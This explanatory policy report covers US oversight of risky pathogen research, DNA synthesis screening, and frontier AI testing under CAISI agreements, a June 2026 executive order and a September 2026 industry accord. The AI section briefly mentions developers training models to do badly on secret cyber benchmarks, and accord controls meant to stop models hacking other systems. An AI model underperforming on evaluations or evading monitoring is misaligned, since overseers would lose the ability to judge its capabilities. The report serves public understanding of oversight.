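Checks by suppliers can catch people who would never register. Someone who wants to build a virus usually has to buy DNA, and the seller can compare the order with the sequences of known pathogens and check that the customer is legitimate. This screening is more useful for stopping impostors than for determining whether a real scientist's experiment is wise, so it might not have stopped the horsepox project. The Alberta team bought its DNA by mail order, but a well-known virologist at a large university would probably have passed the check.

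Gene synthesis companies started screening voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private groups developed screening software for the companies. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, later adopted a common protocol for checking orders and customers.

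The White House turned this practice into a funding condition in April 2024. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, recipients of federal life-science money had to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework. An executive order in May 2025 sent the framework back for revision. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

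The new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, is much stricter than the old one:

- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- They must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
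- NIST will try to get dangerous orders past the screeners and suppliers, where the 2024 framework relied largely on suppliers vouching for themselves.
- Buyers who break the rules can lose their federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

All of this still depends on federal money. The White House can tell agencies what terms to put in their grants, but it generally needs a statute to impose the same duty on every DNA company and customer. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that the 2025 order asked for a strategy for screening outside federal funding. The November policy includes the hope that it "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders," but the Nuclear Threat Initiative found nothing in it that would make this happen.

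A company that sells DNA to both universities and private laboratories may find it simplest to screen every customer. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and it can undercut competitors that do. This helps explain why major American DNA manufacturers want a law that would regulate them. In June 2026 some of their leaders joined the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

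Congress has bills on the security of gene synthesis but has not passed one. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in January, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would have the Commerce Department write binding rules and would require gene synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers, according to Cotton's office in *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). A House bill on the security of DNA synthesis followed on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). A more modest House proposal, the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), would support developing screening standards.

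Any of these bills not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to merge the two main bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is fairly optimistic about the politics, given the support from both parties and industry, but counts congressional gridlock among the main obstacles. She also raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit.

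### Is risky private work too rare to need a law?

The case against legislating is reasonable. Few laboratories make pathogens more dangerous. The 2014 pause halted 21 projects, and the P3CO panel received only four in seven years. A company has even less reason than a university to do such work, since it cannot easily sell the result and would face ruinous lawsuits after an accident. Horsepox is one of very few well-known private examples, and the virus was probably harmless to people. The Reedley committee concluded that the labeled pathogens there, apart from the possible Ebola, did not fit a bioweapons program. A broad law might burden thousands of ordinary laboratories to catch a handful of bad projects, or none.

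The counts of 21 projects and four referrals cover only federally funded research, so they provide almost no information about companies. Howell estimates that roughly a quarter of American pathogen research takes place in the private sector, but that share includes a lot of routine work, and the estimate doesn't measure how much of the research is dangerous. The House committee pointed out that nobody knows whether there are other laboratories like Reedley because nobody monitors for them.

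The known cases were discovered through luck or candor. The Alberta scientists volunteered what they had done, Harper noticed a hose, and the Las Vegas police got a tip. Without knowing how often clandestine laboratories are discovered, no one can tell from these cases whether the problem is negligible or serious. If half are discovered, finding two suggests that there were about four. If only one in 50 is, it suggests about 100. These rates are only illustrations, and both laboratories had links to the same man, so the two discoveries are not independent.

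So the rarity of this work is a better argument for a narrow law than for no law. A duty to notify the government would impose little total burden if very few private laboratories do the work, and if many do, the government needs to know. The main burden would fall on laboratories that cannot tell whether the rule covers them, as happened during the 2014 pause, so the definition would have to be clear enough for a company to apply without a lawyer.

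The government has started to collect a small part of this information. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report their privately funded gain-of-function work of this kind every year. Other institutions are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. According to a footnote, stopping the most dangerous work at every American institution would require a statute.

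A duty to notify would have worked better on Tonix than on Zhu. Tonix is an established company with a reputation and investors to protect, and it would probably have filed the form, but Zhu was living under a false name and would not have. For people like him, the useful checks are oversight of those who sell pathogens and DNA, and a federal office that must respond when a town reports a suspicious warehouse. Costa's bill, H.R. 5747, would create a team to respond to suspicious high-containment laboratories and require regular evaluations of such laboratories, which resembles what GAO asked for in 2009. In February 2026, the bill and a companion proposal to train local police and first responders were in a House subcommittee.

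## From a single federal policy to a funding ban, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, the White House issued a single policy to replace the DURC rules and the P3CO framework, and gave universities a year to prepare for it. On May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days. The replacement took more than 14 months, and it bars federal agencies from funding a class of research that had only required review under earlier rules.

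### The 2024 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) sorted research into two categories. Category 1 replaced DURC and its list of 15 agents and toxins. It covered every select agent, all the pathogens in NIH's highest risk group and most of those in the next-highest group. An experiment on one of these agents qualified if experts could reasonably expect it to have one of nine effects, such as making the agent more transmissible, and if someone could misuse the results with little or no modification.

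The list left out HIV, the tuberculosis bacterium and the milder form of the mpox virus. But it did cover the milder mpox virus if that virus carried virulence genes from the deadlier form. Bernard Moss had described a similar experiment to *Science* in 2022.

Category 2 replaced P3CO. It covered enhanced pathogens that would probably spread uncontrollably in people and cause at least moderate disease, whereas P3CO had required high virulence. The definition applied "regardless of its progenitor agent," so NIH could no longer exclude a project, as it had the EcoHealth grant, because nobody had shown that the original virus infected humans. As GAO had recommended, the policy also defined "reasonably anticipated" to mean that relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood," which ruled out results that were technically possible but highly unlikely. An experiment with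 a one in five chance of creating a pandemic virus would almost certainly have needed review.

The policy applied to every agency that funds such work. Before then, only the health department had built a review process under the 2017 guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025).

The 2024 policy changed less about who made the decisions. The scientist made the first assessment, a review committee at the scientist's institution confirmed it, and the funding agency checked the result. The agency then ruled on Category 1 projects and sent Category 2 projects to a departmental panel, which could only make recommendations. The policy did not cover institutions with no federal funding.

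### An order one day before the start date

Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), introduced the term "dangerous gain-of-function research." It meant work that makes an agent more harmful or more transmissible, could have significant consequences for society, and seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes. Those outcomes closely followed the seven effects in the 2012 DURC policy. The order set three main tasks for OSTP:

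- write guidance for agencies on suspending federal funding for such research, at least until a new policy was complete, and on ending it in countries such as China
- revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, by September 2, 2025
- develop a strategy within 180 days, by November 1, to "govern, limit, and track" such research done without federal money, and propose legislation if existing powers were not enough

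The third task was new. As the Congressional Research Service noted, previous policies had not covered research without federal funding.

The order also made the funding condition harsher. Every life-science grant would have to state that compliance was "material" to the government's decision to pay. That word comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain federal money by making false statements. An institution could lose its current funding and be ineligible for new grants for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers had broken the rules.

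NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed some of these measures but warned that the order endangered research that protects Americans from biological threats.

### Fourteen months of suspension

Within two days, on May 7, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) withdrew the agency's instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy and refused new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. As of May 9, no other federal agency had told its grantees what to do, according to the Congressional Research Service. Universities had already spent a year building procedures for the 2024 policy.

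A second notice, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) of June 18, suspended existing projects in the United States and ended projects in countries of concern or without adequate oversight. Grantees had 12 days to search their work for anything NIH had missed. The executive order allowed agencies to make exceptions if they reported them to OSTP, but NIH said it would not accept requests for exceptions. NIH had exempted almost half of the affected projects during the 2014 pause.

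In July 2025 NIH announced that it was suspending 40 projects. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reported that the list pleased almost nobody. It included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, and hardly any virology. About half of the projects concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and the 2024 policy had deliberately left it off the Category 1 list.

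Richard Ebright of Rutgers, who had praised the executive order, said the NIH staff in charge of virology grants had "simply nullified" it by not reporting projects they had funded. He said dozens of experiments on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition and were still under way. Ebright has opposed this research for years, and nobody has published an independent check of his count. The staff may have concluded in good faith that those projects could not have "significant societal consequences," a phrase the order did not define. Either way, the people who had funded the projects were again helping to decide which ones the rule covered.

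The White House missed its September 2 deadline for a new policy. In August, NIH had parted ways with two outside advisers who wanted tight restrictions. One of them, the Rutgers geneticist Bryce Nickels, had reviewed drafts of the policy and told Britschgi that the White House had no practical reason to miss it. He said officials were arguing over how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. OSTP did not respond to Britschgi's request for comment.

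### What the 2026 policy prohibits

OSTP approved the replacement on July 20, 2026, and the White House released it on July 28. NIH's director called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research (Bhattacharya 2026, *Announcement*). It bars federal agencies from funding work with a biological agent that could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. The outcomes, which follow the 2012 list of effects, are a more harmful agent, a disrupted immune response or vaccine, resistance to treatment or detection, greater stability or easier spread, a change in the hosts or tissues the agent infects, a more susceptible population, and the re-creation of an eradicated or extinct agent.

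The new text is broader in several places. The first outcome includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. The outcome on disrupting vaccines no longer has the 2012 policy's exception for work with a clinical or agricultural reason. The text also has no list of organisms, so the ban would cover a federally funded version of the horsepox project if reviewers thought the consequences could be serious enough.

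The policy has a second tier for "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which *could potentially* lead to one of the seven outcomes. Agencies may fund this research after a review confirms that it does not belong in the prohibited tier. The definition of "potential" reuses the "non-trivial likelihood" test from 2024, but the text does not define the "substantial risk" that makes an experiment forbidden. An experiment with a one in five chance of producing a more transmissible virus clearly passes the lower threshold. The scientist needs a review if it passes only that threshold, but has to give up the project if it also passes the higher one.

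The policy also bans federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, or with institutions or individuals of concern abroad. For other countries, the head of the funding agency has to judge whether local oversight is good enough.

### One review body for the whole government

The text issued by the U.S. government takes a proposal through five stages:

1. Before applying, the lead scientist decides whether the work meets either definition and confirms the answer in writing.
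2. An official at the institution certifies the application. If the work might qualify, the scientist and the institution's review committee also analyze its risks and benefits.
3. A funding agency that is considering the proposal checks the scientist's answer and looks for projects that the scientist or institution missed.
4. Potentially dangerous work goes to a single "independent third-party review body," with a full risk assessment and a plan to change the experiment so that it stays out of the prohibited tier.
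5. The body makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days, and the agency decides.

This fixes some of P3CO's weaknesses. One body serves every agency, its members' names are public, and it must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. Members must confirm they have no conflicts of interest. Scientists who discover mid-project that their work may be prohibited must stop and notify the funder within 24 hours, whereas NIH had never told EcoHealth what "immediate" notification meant.

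The body is less independent than the label "independent third-party" suggests. The funding agencies set it up, and federal officials can sit on it. It also cannot stop a grant. Agencies may not fund prohibited research, but nothing in the text requires an agency to accept the body's finding that a project is prohibited. This gap may never matter in practice, since NIAID followed the P3CO panel's advice every time. It would matter most when an agency badly wanted to fund a project, which is when outside review is most useful.

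The audit power is a bigger improvement. The body may randomly check up to 25 percent of the written statements in which scientists deny that their work is potentially dangerous. The P3CO panel had no way to learn about projects that nobody sent it.

The policy caps audits at 25 percent and sets no minimum, so how much they achieve depends on how many the body does. If *k* denials are wrong and the body checks a random share *q* of all denials, its chance of picking at least one wrong denial is about 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. With five wrong denials in a year, the chance is about 76 percent if the body checks a quarter of all denials and 23 percent if it checks one in twenty. These illustrative figures assume the auditors recognize every mistake they see. Because every applicant for federal life-science money has to make a statement, checking even one in twenty denials could be a lot of work.

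Audits also make the penalties more credible. A false denial can immediately end federal funding for a researcher or a whole institution, and bar them from new life-science funding for up to five years. An unnecessary review takes a university some paperwork and perhaps three months, so its lawyers will probably prefer to declare a doubtful project. Under P3CO, the program staff at NIAID had the opposite incentive. The danger now is that scientists will avoid useful work near the boundary so that they don't have to declare it.

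The White House leads a group that aligns agencies' plans for applying these rules, and it has "final clearance" of each plan. That should stop agencies from interpreting the same definition differently, but it also means that every plan can be delayed in the same office. The head of a funding agency can request a faster review, within 30 days, during a declared emergency or when the research is critical to national security, but must consult OSTP and the national security adviser. The faster review looks like a compromise in the argument Nickels described, because the project still goes to the review body.

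### What the policy requires of private work

The ban applies to federal funding, so what a laboratory may do with private money depends on whether its institution also takes federal money.

An institution with any federal life-science funding must evaluate all of its life-science research against the policy's definitions, however that research is funded. It must also report its privately funded work in both tiers to its main federal funder each year. The policy does not forbid privately funded work, and only "strongly" encourages the institution to develop procedures to prevent and stop the kind barred from federal funding. Boston University, for example, said it had paid for its 2022 chimera experiments itself. A university that did the same now would have to assess such an experiment and report it if it met either definition, but could lawfully go ahead. The federal funder might not receive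 the yearly report until after the work was over.

The public may learn little from these reports. The executive order had asked for a public source of information on dangerous research, including privately funded work as far as the law allowed. The policy lets agencies treat the private reports as proprietary business information, although the agencies must pass what they learn to the White House.

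Institutions without federal funding have no duty to report anything. The policy strongly encourages them to set up equivalent oversight, and warns that failing to do so "may affect future eligibility for federal funding and contracting." A biotechnology company that hopes for a government vaccine contract might take that warning seriously, but one that never expects to deal with the government can ignore it.

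According to the policy's first footnote, going further would require a statute, and an interagency working group "will" explore regulation, legislation or other actions for privately funded research. The government was still planning to explore these options almost nine months after November 1, 2025, the executive order's deadline for a finished strategy and any legislative proposal.

### The exemption for computational research

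Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves an entity of concern. The exemption covers software that designs "novel forms of biological agents." The policy applies once someone proposes to use federal money to make the agent in a laboratory. The 2024 policy also left computational work to voluntary guidance.

There is a good reason to treat the two differently, since a computer file cannot infect a laboratory worker. But the file can still help someone else make the organism. The policy exempts projects that produce only dangerous information, even though its definition of negative societal consequences includes an "information hazard" and scientists have to consider informational risks when they assess their own proposals. With the design step exempt, the government is relying more on later checks, particularly the screening of DNA orders.

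OSTP will convene another interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, including computational research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the administration chose monitoring over a ban on funding for biological research that uses AI. The policy gives the group no power to review or stop a project.

### The October and November deadlines

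The agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to publish guidance for institutions. These periods ended on October 18 and November 17, 2026, if counted from the date on the policy. Cobb (2026), writing for a federation of biology societies in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the policy's release, which would move both dates back by eight days.

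All of these dates had passed by early December, but it is unclear whether the agencies met them. In early September, before either deadline, NIH's status page, *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, still listed the flagged research as paused. The text is also inconsistent about how long agencies have to issue their guidance. Its opening section gives them 180 days, until January 16, 2027, but a later section gives them 120. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period.

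NIH will let the projects suspended in 2025 resume only when the guidance and the review body both exist. This condition is better than the one for ending the 2014 pause because outsiders can check whether a body has members and whether an agency has published its guidance. But it still concerns procedures rather than risk, and any delay again holds up the researchers, some of whom had already waited more than a year when the policy came out.

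### NIH's draft biosafety policy

On August 19, 2026, NIH also proposed replacing its oldest rules, the 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA. Those guidelines cover research that uses genetic engineering, so they apply to a laboratory that engineers a harmless bacterium but may not apply to one that grows a dangerous natural virus. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending coverage to research that poses any known or potential risk to human health and involves natural pathogens, genetically modified organisms other than plants, toxins or prions. NIH also promises to remove "red tape" for low-risk work.

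The draft would also cover more private research than the current guidelines do. It would apply to non-NIH projects at an institution that receives "any NIH funding," even if NIH does not support genetic engineering there.

It would also change what institutions must submit to NIH. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), each institution would replace the annual updates on its biosafety committee with a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for four years at a time. Institutions would also have to report every incident at biosafety level 3 or 4, every confirmed or potential laboratory infection, and any release that might endanger the community. NIH has drafted a standard form for these reports. In time, the reports could supply some of the accident data that Gryphon could not find in 2015, although only from institutions that receive NIH funding.

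The comment period closed on October 19, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. NIH asked for ideas on encouraging voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund, which this policy would not cover either.

### Objections to the ban

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) thinks the government has prohibited too much. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the society's statement that shutting down broadly defined categories of research would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats." Allen Segal, the ASM's chief strategy officer, saw some value in pushing other countries toward American standards, but within the US he would prefer that the government invest in facilities and training so that scientists can do the work safely.

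The policy does not ban the development of essential medical products or defenses against bioterrorism, as its defenders can point out, but a footnote to the list of prohibited research weakens this protection. It says that some of the prohibited research will contribute to such products, and that this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm. A scientist may therefore have to weigh an experiment's benefits against its risks to find out whether it is prohibited, and two reasonable people could reach opposite answers.

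Some supporters of regulation have a similar complaint. Marc Lipsitch, now at Stanford, has argued for stricter controls for more than a decade. He said the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive," according to SEJ's news digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, was harsher and thought the policy was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease.

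The evidence so far supports Lipsitch over the U.S. government, which calls the policy a "single, clear standard." When NIH applied almost the same definition in 2025, it suspended tuberculosis projects while, if Ebright is right, dozens of experiments on SARS, MERS and bird flu continued. The policy's text is also contradictory on the second tier. Agencies may fund potentially dangerous research after review, but under the policy's definitions, a risk mitigation plan is not a plan for allowing such research.

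Good guidance could solve much of this. The White House published worked examples alongside the 2024 policy and gave institutions a year to study them. In 2026 it announced the ban and left the guidance for later. Gronvall's claim that the policy is meant to discourage ordinary research is harder to support, since nothing in the text shows that intention, but vague rules with a five-year penalty could still discourage it.

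### A board that could refuse

The Risky Research Review Act would let an independent board decide whether agencies may fund high-risk life-science research, a power the 2026 review body lacks. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would create a life sciences research security board within the executive branch to review proposals and vote on whether to allow the funding. The Senate's homeland security committee approved a version in the previous Congress, and sponsors reintroduced the bill in both chambers in 2025.

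If the reviewers' vote were binding, the agency that wants a project could no longer overrule them. A board created by statute would also be harder to abolish, because Congress would have to repeal the law. One president's science office wrote the 2024 policy, and the next president's order displaced it a day before it was due to start.

The same features also have disadvantages. An overly cautious board could block valuable research, and no funding agency could correct it. A definition written into law is also slow to change when the science changes. The board would also need a way to find projects that scientists and agencies fail to declare, a problem the 2026 policy begins to address with audits.

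Even this bill deals only with federal funding. The board could stop NIH from paying for an experiment, but it would have no authority over the same experiment if a company paid for it. Like the bills on DNA screening, this one will lapse if the current Congress ends without enacting it.

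## Who oversees frontier AI in Washington

Most rules on dangerous biology apply as conditions of federal grants, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not need a federal grant to build frontier models. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring them to submit new models for review. The administration has relied instead on testing agreements, an executive order, an accord with company leaders and a White House task force. Several agencies now have a role in testing frontier models, but the published terms do not give any of them the power to stop a release.

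### CAISI and its testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that will also verify DNA-screening software. CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed its first testing agreements in 2024. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's 2025 strategy, America's AI Action Plan.

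The agreements provide for pre-deployment evaluation (testing a model for dangerous capabilities before its release), testing after release, and joint research. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models not yet available to the public.

Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with the safeguards weakened or removed. A commercial model may refuse to help with a cyberattack even though it is capable of carrying one out. Testing the unguarded version shows what someone could do with the model if they got past the refusals or stole it.

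CAISI also convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of specialists from across the government who can join evaluations and regularly comment on them. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, so the specialists can use knowledge they could not share with a company's own testers. The specialists are also more independent than NIAID's referral committee was, because their agencies do not sell AI models.

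But the taskforce has no more power over a release than the NSABB had over the bird flu papers. NIST says the agreements are meant to share information, encourage "voluntary product improvements" and keep the government informed about what AI can do. If CAISI finds that a model could help someone attack a power grid, it can warn the developer and other agencies, but the developer decides what to do.

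CAISI also depends on the companies for access to unreleased models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, a role that partly serves the companies whose products it tests. Its evaluators are not necessarily lenient, and their findings may well be blunt in private. But the 40 evaluations show only that CAISI is busy. Judging its effectiveness would require knowing what it found and what the developers changed as a result.

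### The order of June 2, 2026

President Trump took office opposed to regulating AI, and in January 2025 he revoked Biden's 2023 order, which had required some developers to report to the government. By the spring of 2026, new models could reportedly find and exploit software flaws faster than earlier models. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* describes Trump's response as a notable turn toward concern about safety and security.

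The White House had planned for Trump to sign the order at an event with technology executives on May 21, but he canceled it because he disliked the text. He told reporters he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way" of America's lead over China. He then signed a revised order on June 2 without a ceremony, Fortune (2026) reported. An earlier draft had given the government 90 days with a new model, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), and the final version gave it up to 30. By comparison, the 2026 biology policy gives its review body a target of 90 days for a single proposal.

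The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to set up a process that would work as follows:

1. National security and cybersecurity agencies develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model."
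2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that threshold.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects classified networks, makes the coverage decision after consulting other officials.
4. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners."
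5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, so that organizations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

The 30 days therefore run up to the release to trusted partners, although summaries of the order often describe them as the last 30 days before public release. If a company gave a few banks and utilities early access on October 1 and released its model to everyone on November 1, the government could have the model from about September 1, two months before the public. The order does not specify when the 30 days would run if the company skipped the partner stage. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offered two days of access would still be within the order's terms.

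Only cyber capabilities count toward the threshold. A model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but was mediocre at hacking, would not be a covered frontier model. The 2012 DURC list similarly omitted coronaviruses. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks in general, so CAISI could still examine such a model if the developer provided it.

There is good reason to classify the benchmarks, because publishing them could show attackers which techniques the government worries about most and let developers train their models to do badly on the tests. But secrecy also makes it hard for a developer to work out in advance whether its model is covered. Scientists had a similar problem during the 2014 funding pause. The order handles it better than the pause did, because a developer can ask whether its model is covered and the NSA director has to answer. Outside experts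 still cannot check whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

The process also depends on release plans. A company that built a powerful model and used it only internally would have no release date from which to count the 30 days. It could still ask the government to assess the model, but the framework gives it little reason to.

### Which agency does what

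The order divides the work among several departments:

- **The NSA**, part of the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), helps to design the benchmarks, and its director decides which models are covered.
- **The Treasury Department** shares responsibility for the benchmarks and the voluntary framework. It also leads a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.
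- **The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)**, part of the Department of Homeland Security, shares the work on benchmarks and the framework. It also issues binding directives on protecting civilian federal networks and helps places such as rural hospitals and community banks to get defensive tools.
- **The National Cyber Director**, a White House official, advises on the framework, the clearinghouse and the NSA's coverage decisions.
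- **The Commerce Department**, through NIST, has a consulting role in the framework.

The clearinghouse had a deadline of July 2, and the benchmarks and framework were due by August 1.

In early May, the Commerce Department presented CAISI as the main contact for companies that wanted their models tested. Four weeks later, Trump gave three other departments the lead in designing a second testing system, and the order does not mention CAISI by name. A developer with a CAISI agreement could now deal with both CAISI and, under the order, the NSA. WilmerHale advised companies with CAISI agreements to work out how the new framework interacts with those agreements and whether it might supplement them.

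Some division of labor makes sense. The NSA knows much more than a standards agency about how foreign governments break into networks, while CAISI has tested many kinds of model and can deal with companies more openly. Trouble is most likely when the two disagree. The order gives no official the job of reconciling their advice if, for example, CAISI considers a model dangerous because of its biological capabilities but the NSA finds that it falls below the cyber threshold. GAO found the same kind of gap when it tried to count high-containment laboratories.

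The order is clearer about coverage than the biology rules were. A single official outside the developer, the NSA director, decides whether an unreleased model is covered. The weakness comes earlier in the process, because the developer decides whether to bring the model to the NSA at all.

This problem is less serious than it was for the P3CO panel, because only a few companies build frontier models and they usually publicize them widely. The government therefore knows whom to ask, even if it doesn't know exactly what each company has built.

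### Does a new model need federal approval?

Lawyers and critics have questioned how voluntary the process will be in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it voluntary in form but emphasizes the institutions behind it, including the NSA's benchmarks and a "government-managed pre-release review window." EY reports that some opponents feared the order would lead to mandatory reviews and create risks for companies that stayed out.

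The order explicitly calls the framework voluntary and describes the developers' role in terms of what they "would be able to" do. It also states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory requirement for "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. WilmerHale likewise finds that the order creates no government veto over a launch and no mandatory safety testing. Companies that take part still choose their own release dates.

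So a developer can decline to take part, or can take part and release the model despite the NSA's alarm. The order sets no penalty for either. Its only mandatory instructions are to federal agencies, which must secure their networks, set up the clearinghouse and design the framework. It also directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The criminal laws used in those cases already applied to everyone, and they punish attacks after they happen.

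The clause on licensing limits what officials can do under that section of the order. It does not restrict Congress, so approval could still become mandatory. EY thinks a mandatory system would probably need legislation, except in procurement. The government can set conditions for the companies it buys from, so it could require developers to submit their models for review before they bid for federal contracts. WilmerHale also expects that parts of the framework may enter procurement standards.

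A condition on federal contracts would be the closest equivalent to the grant conditions that governed biology. Companies that valued their federal business would comply, but the condition would have the same limit as those on grants, because a company that earned its money elsewhere could refuse. The June order does not impose this condition.

Informal pressure is harder to assess. A developer that wants federal contracts or the president's goodwill may hesitate to ignore a private warning from the NSA. If it delayed a release after the warning, outsiders could not easily tell whether it had taken good advice or given in to a threat, because the assessment behind the warning would be classified. Such warnings could amount to an approval system without legal safeguards for the company or public accountability for the officials.

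The public evidence does not show that this has happened. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, but the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes this as the company's own action. Trump said the next day that the government would not limit the development of AI. For now, releases need no federal approval, but the government has built much of the machinery it would use if Congress required approval.

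### The accord of September 29, 2026

The June order deals with the government's access to models. In September the White House turned to how companies manage them internally. Trump met the leaders of major technology companies on September 29 and published a document he had signed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence," which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities."

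Trump also signed a separate executive order that day that makes "Super Intelligence" the preferred term for AI in federal communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Agencies have to follow that order on vocabulary, while the companies' safety commitments in the accord are voluntary.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four parts as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Companies promise to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough authority. The controls are also supposed to prevent models from hacking into other systems. An "independent external auditor" then assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee evaluates the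 internal and external auditors' reports.

These commitments are useful, especially the outside audit. A company's own safety staff may find it hard to tell their chief executive that an important product is not ready, and an auditor who reports to the board gives them another way to raise the concern. The accord also covers what happens inside a company before release, which the June order mostly does not.

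The auditor's independence is less certain. As Rugaber and colleagues describe the arrangement, each company partners with an auditor, and the reports go to that company's board. A developer could therefore choose a lenient auditor, and a board could keep an alarming report private. Local biosafety committees have a similar conflict of interest, but they must follow NIH's guidelines and publish their minutes.

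Trump called the accord "morally binding," but Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. A company that declined to sign would break no rule. A signatory that never hired an auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might also accuse the signatory of deceiving its customers. This remedy would be indirect because the FTC would have to show that the company misled people, not just that it broke a promise to the White House.

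The accord and the testing program also cover different companies. Microsoft agreed to CAISI testing in May but is not one of the accord's six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May. Such gaps are normal when each company chooses which promises to make, so even the willing companies do not all face the same oversight.

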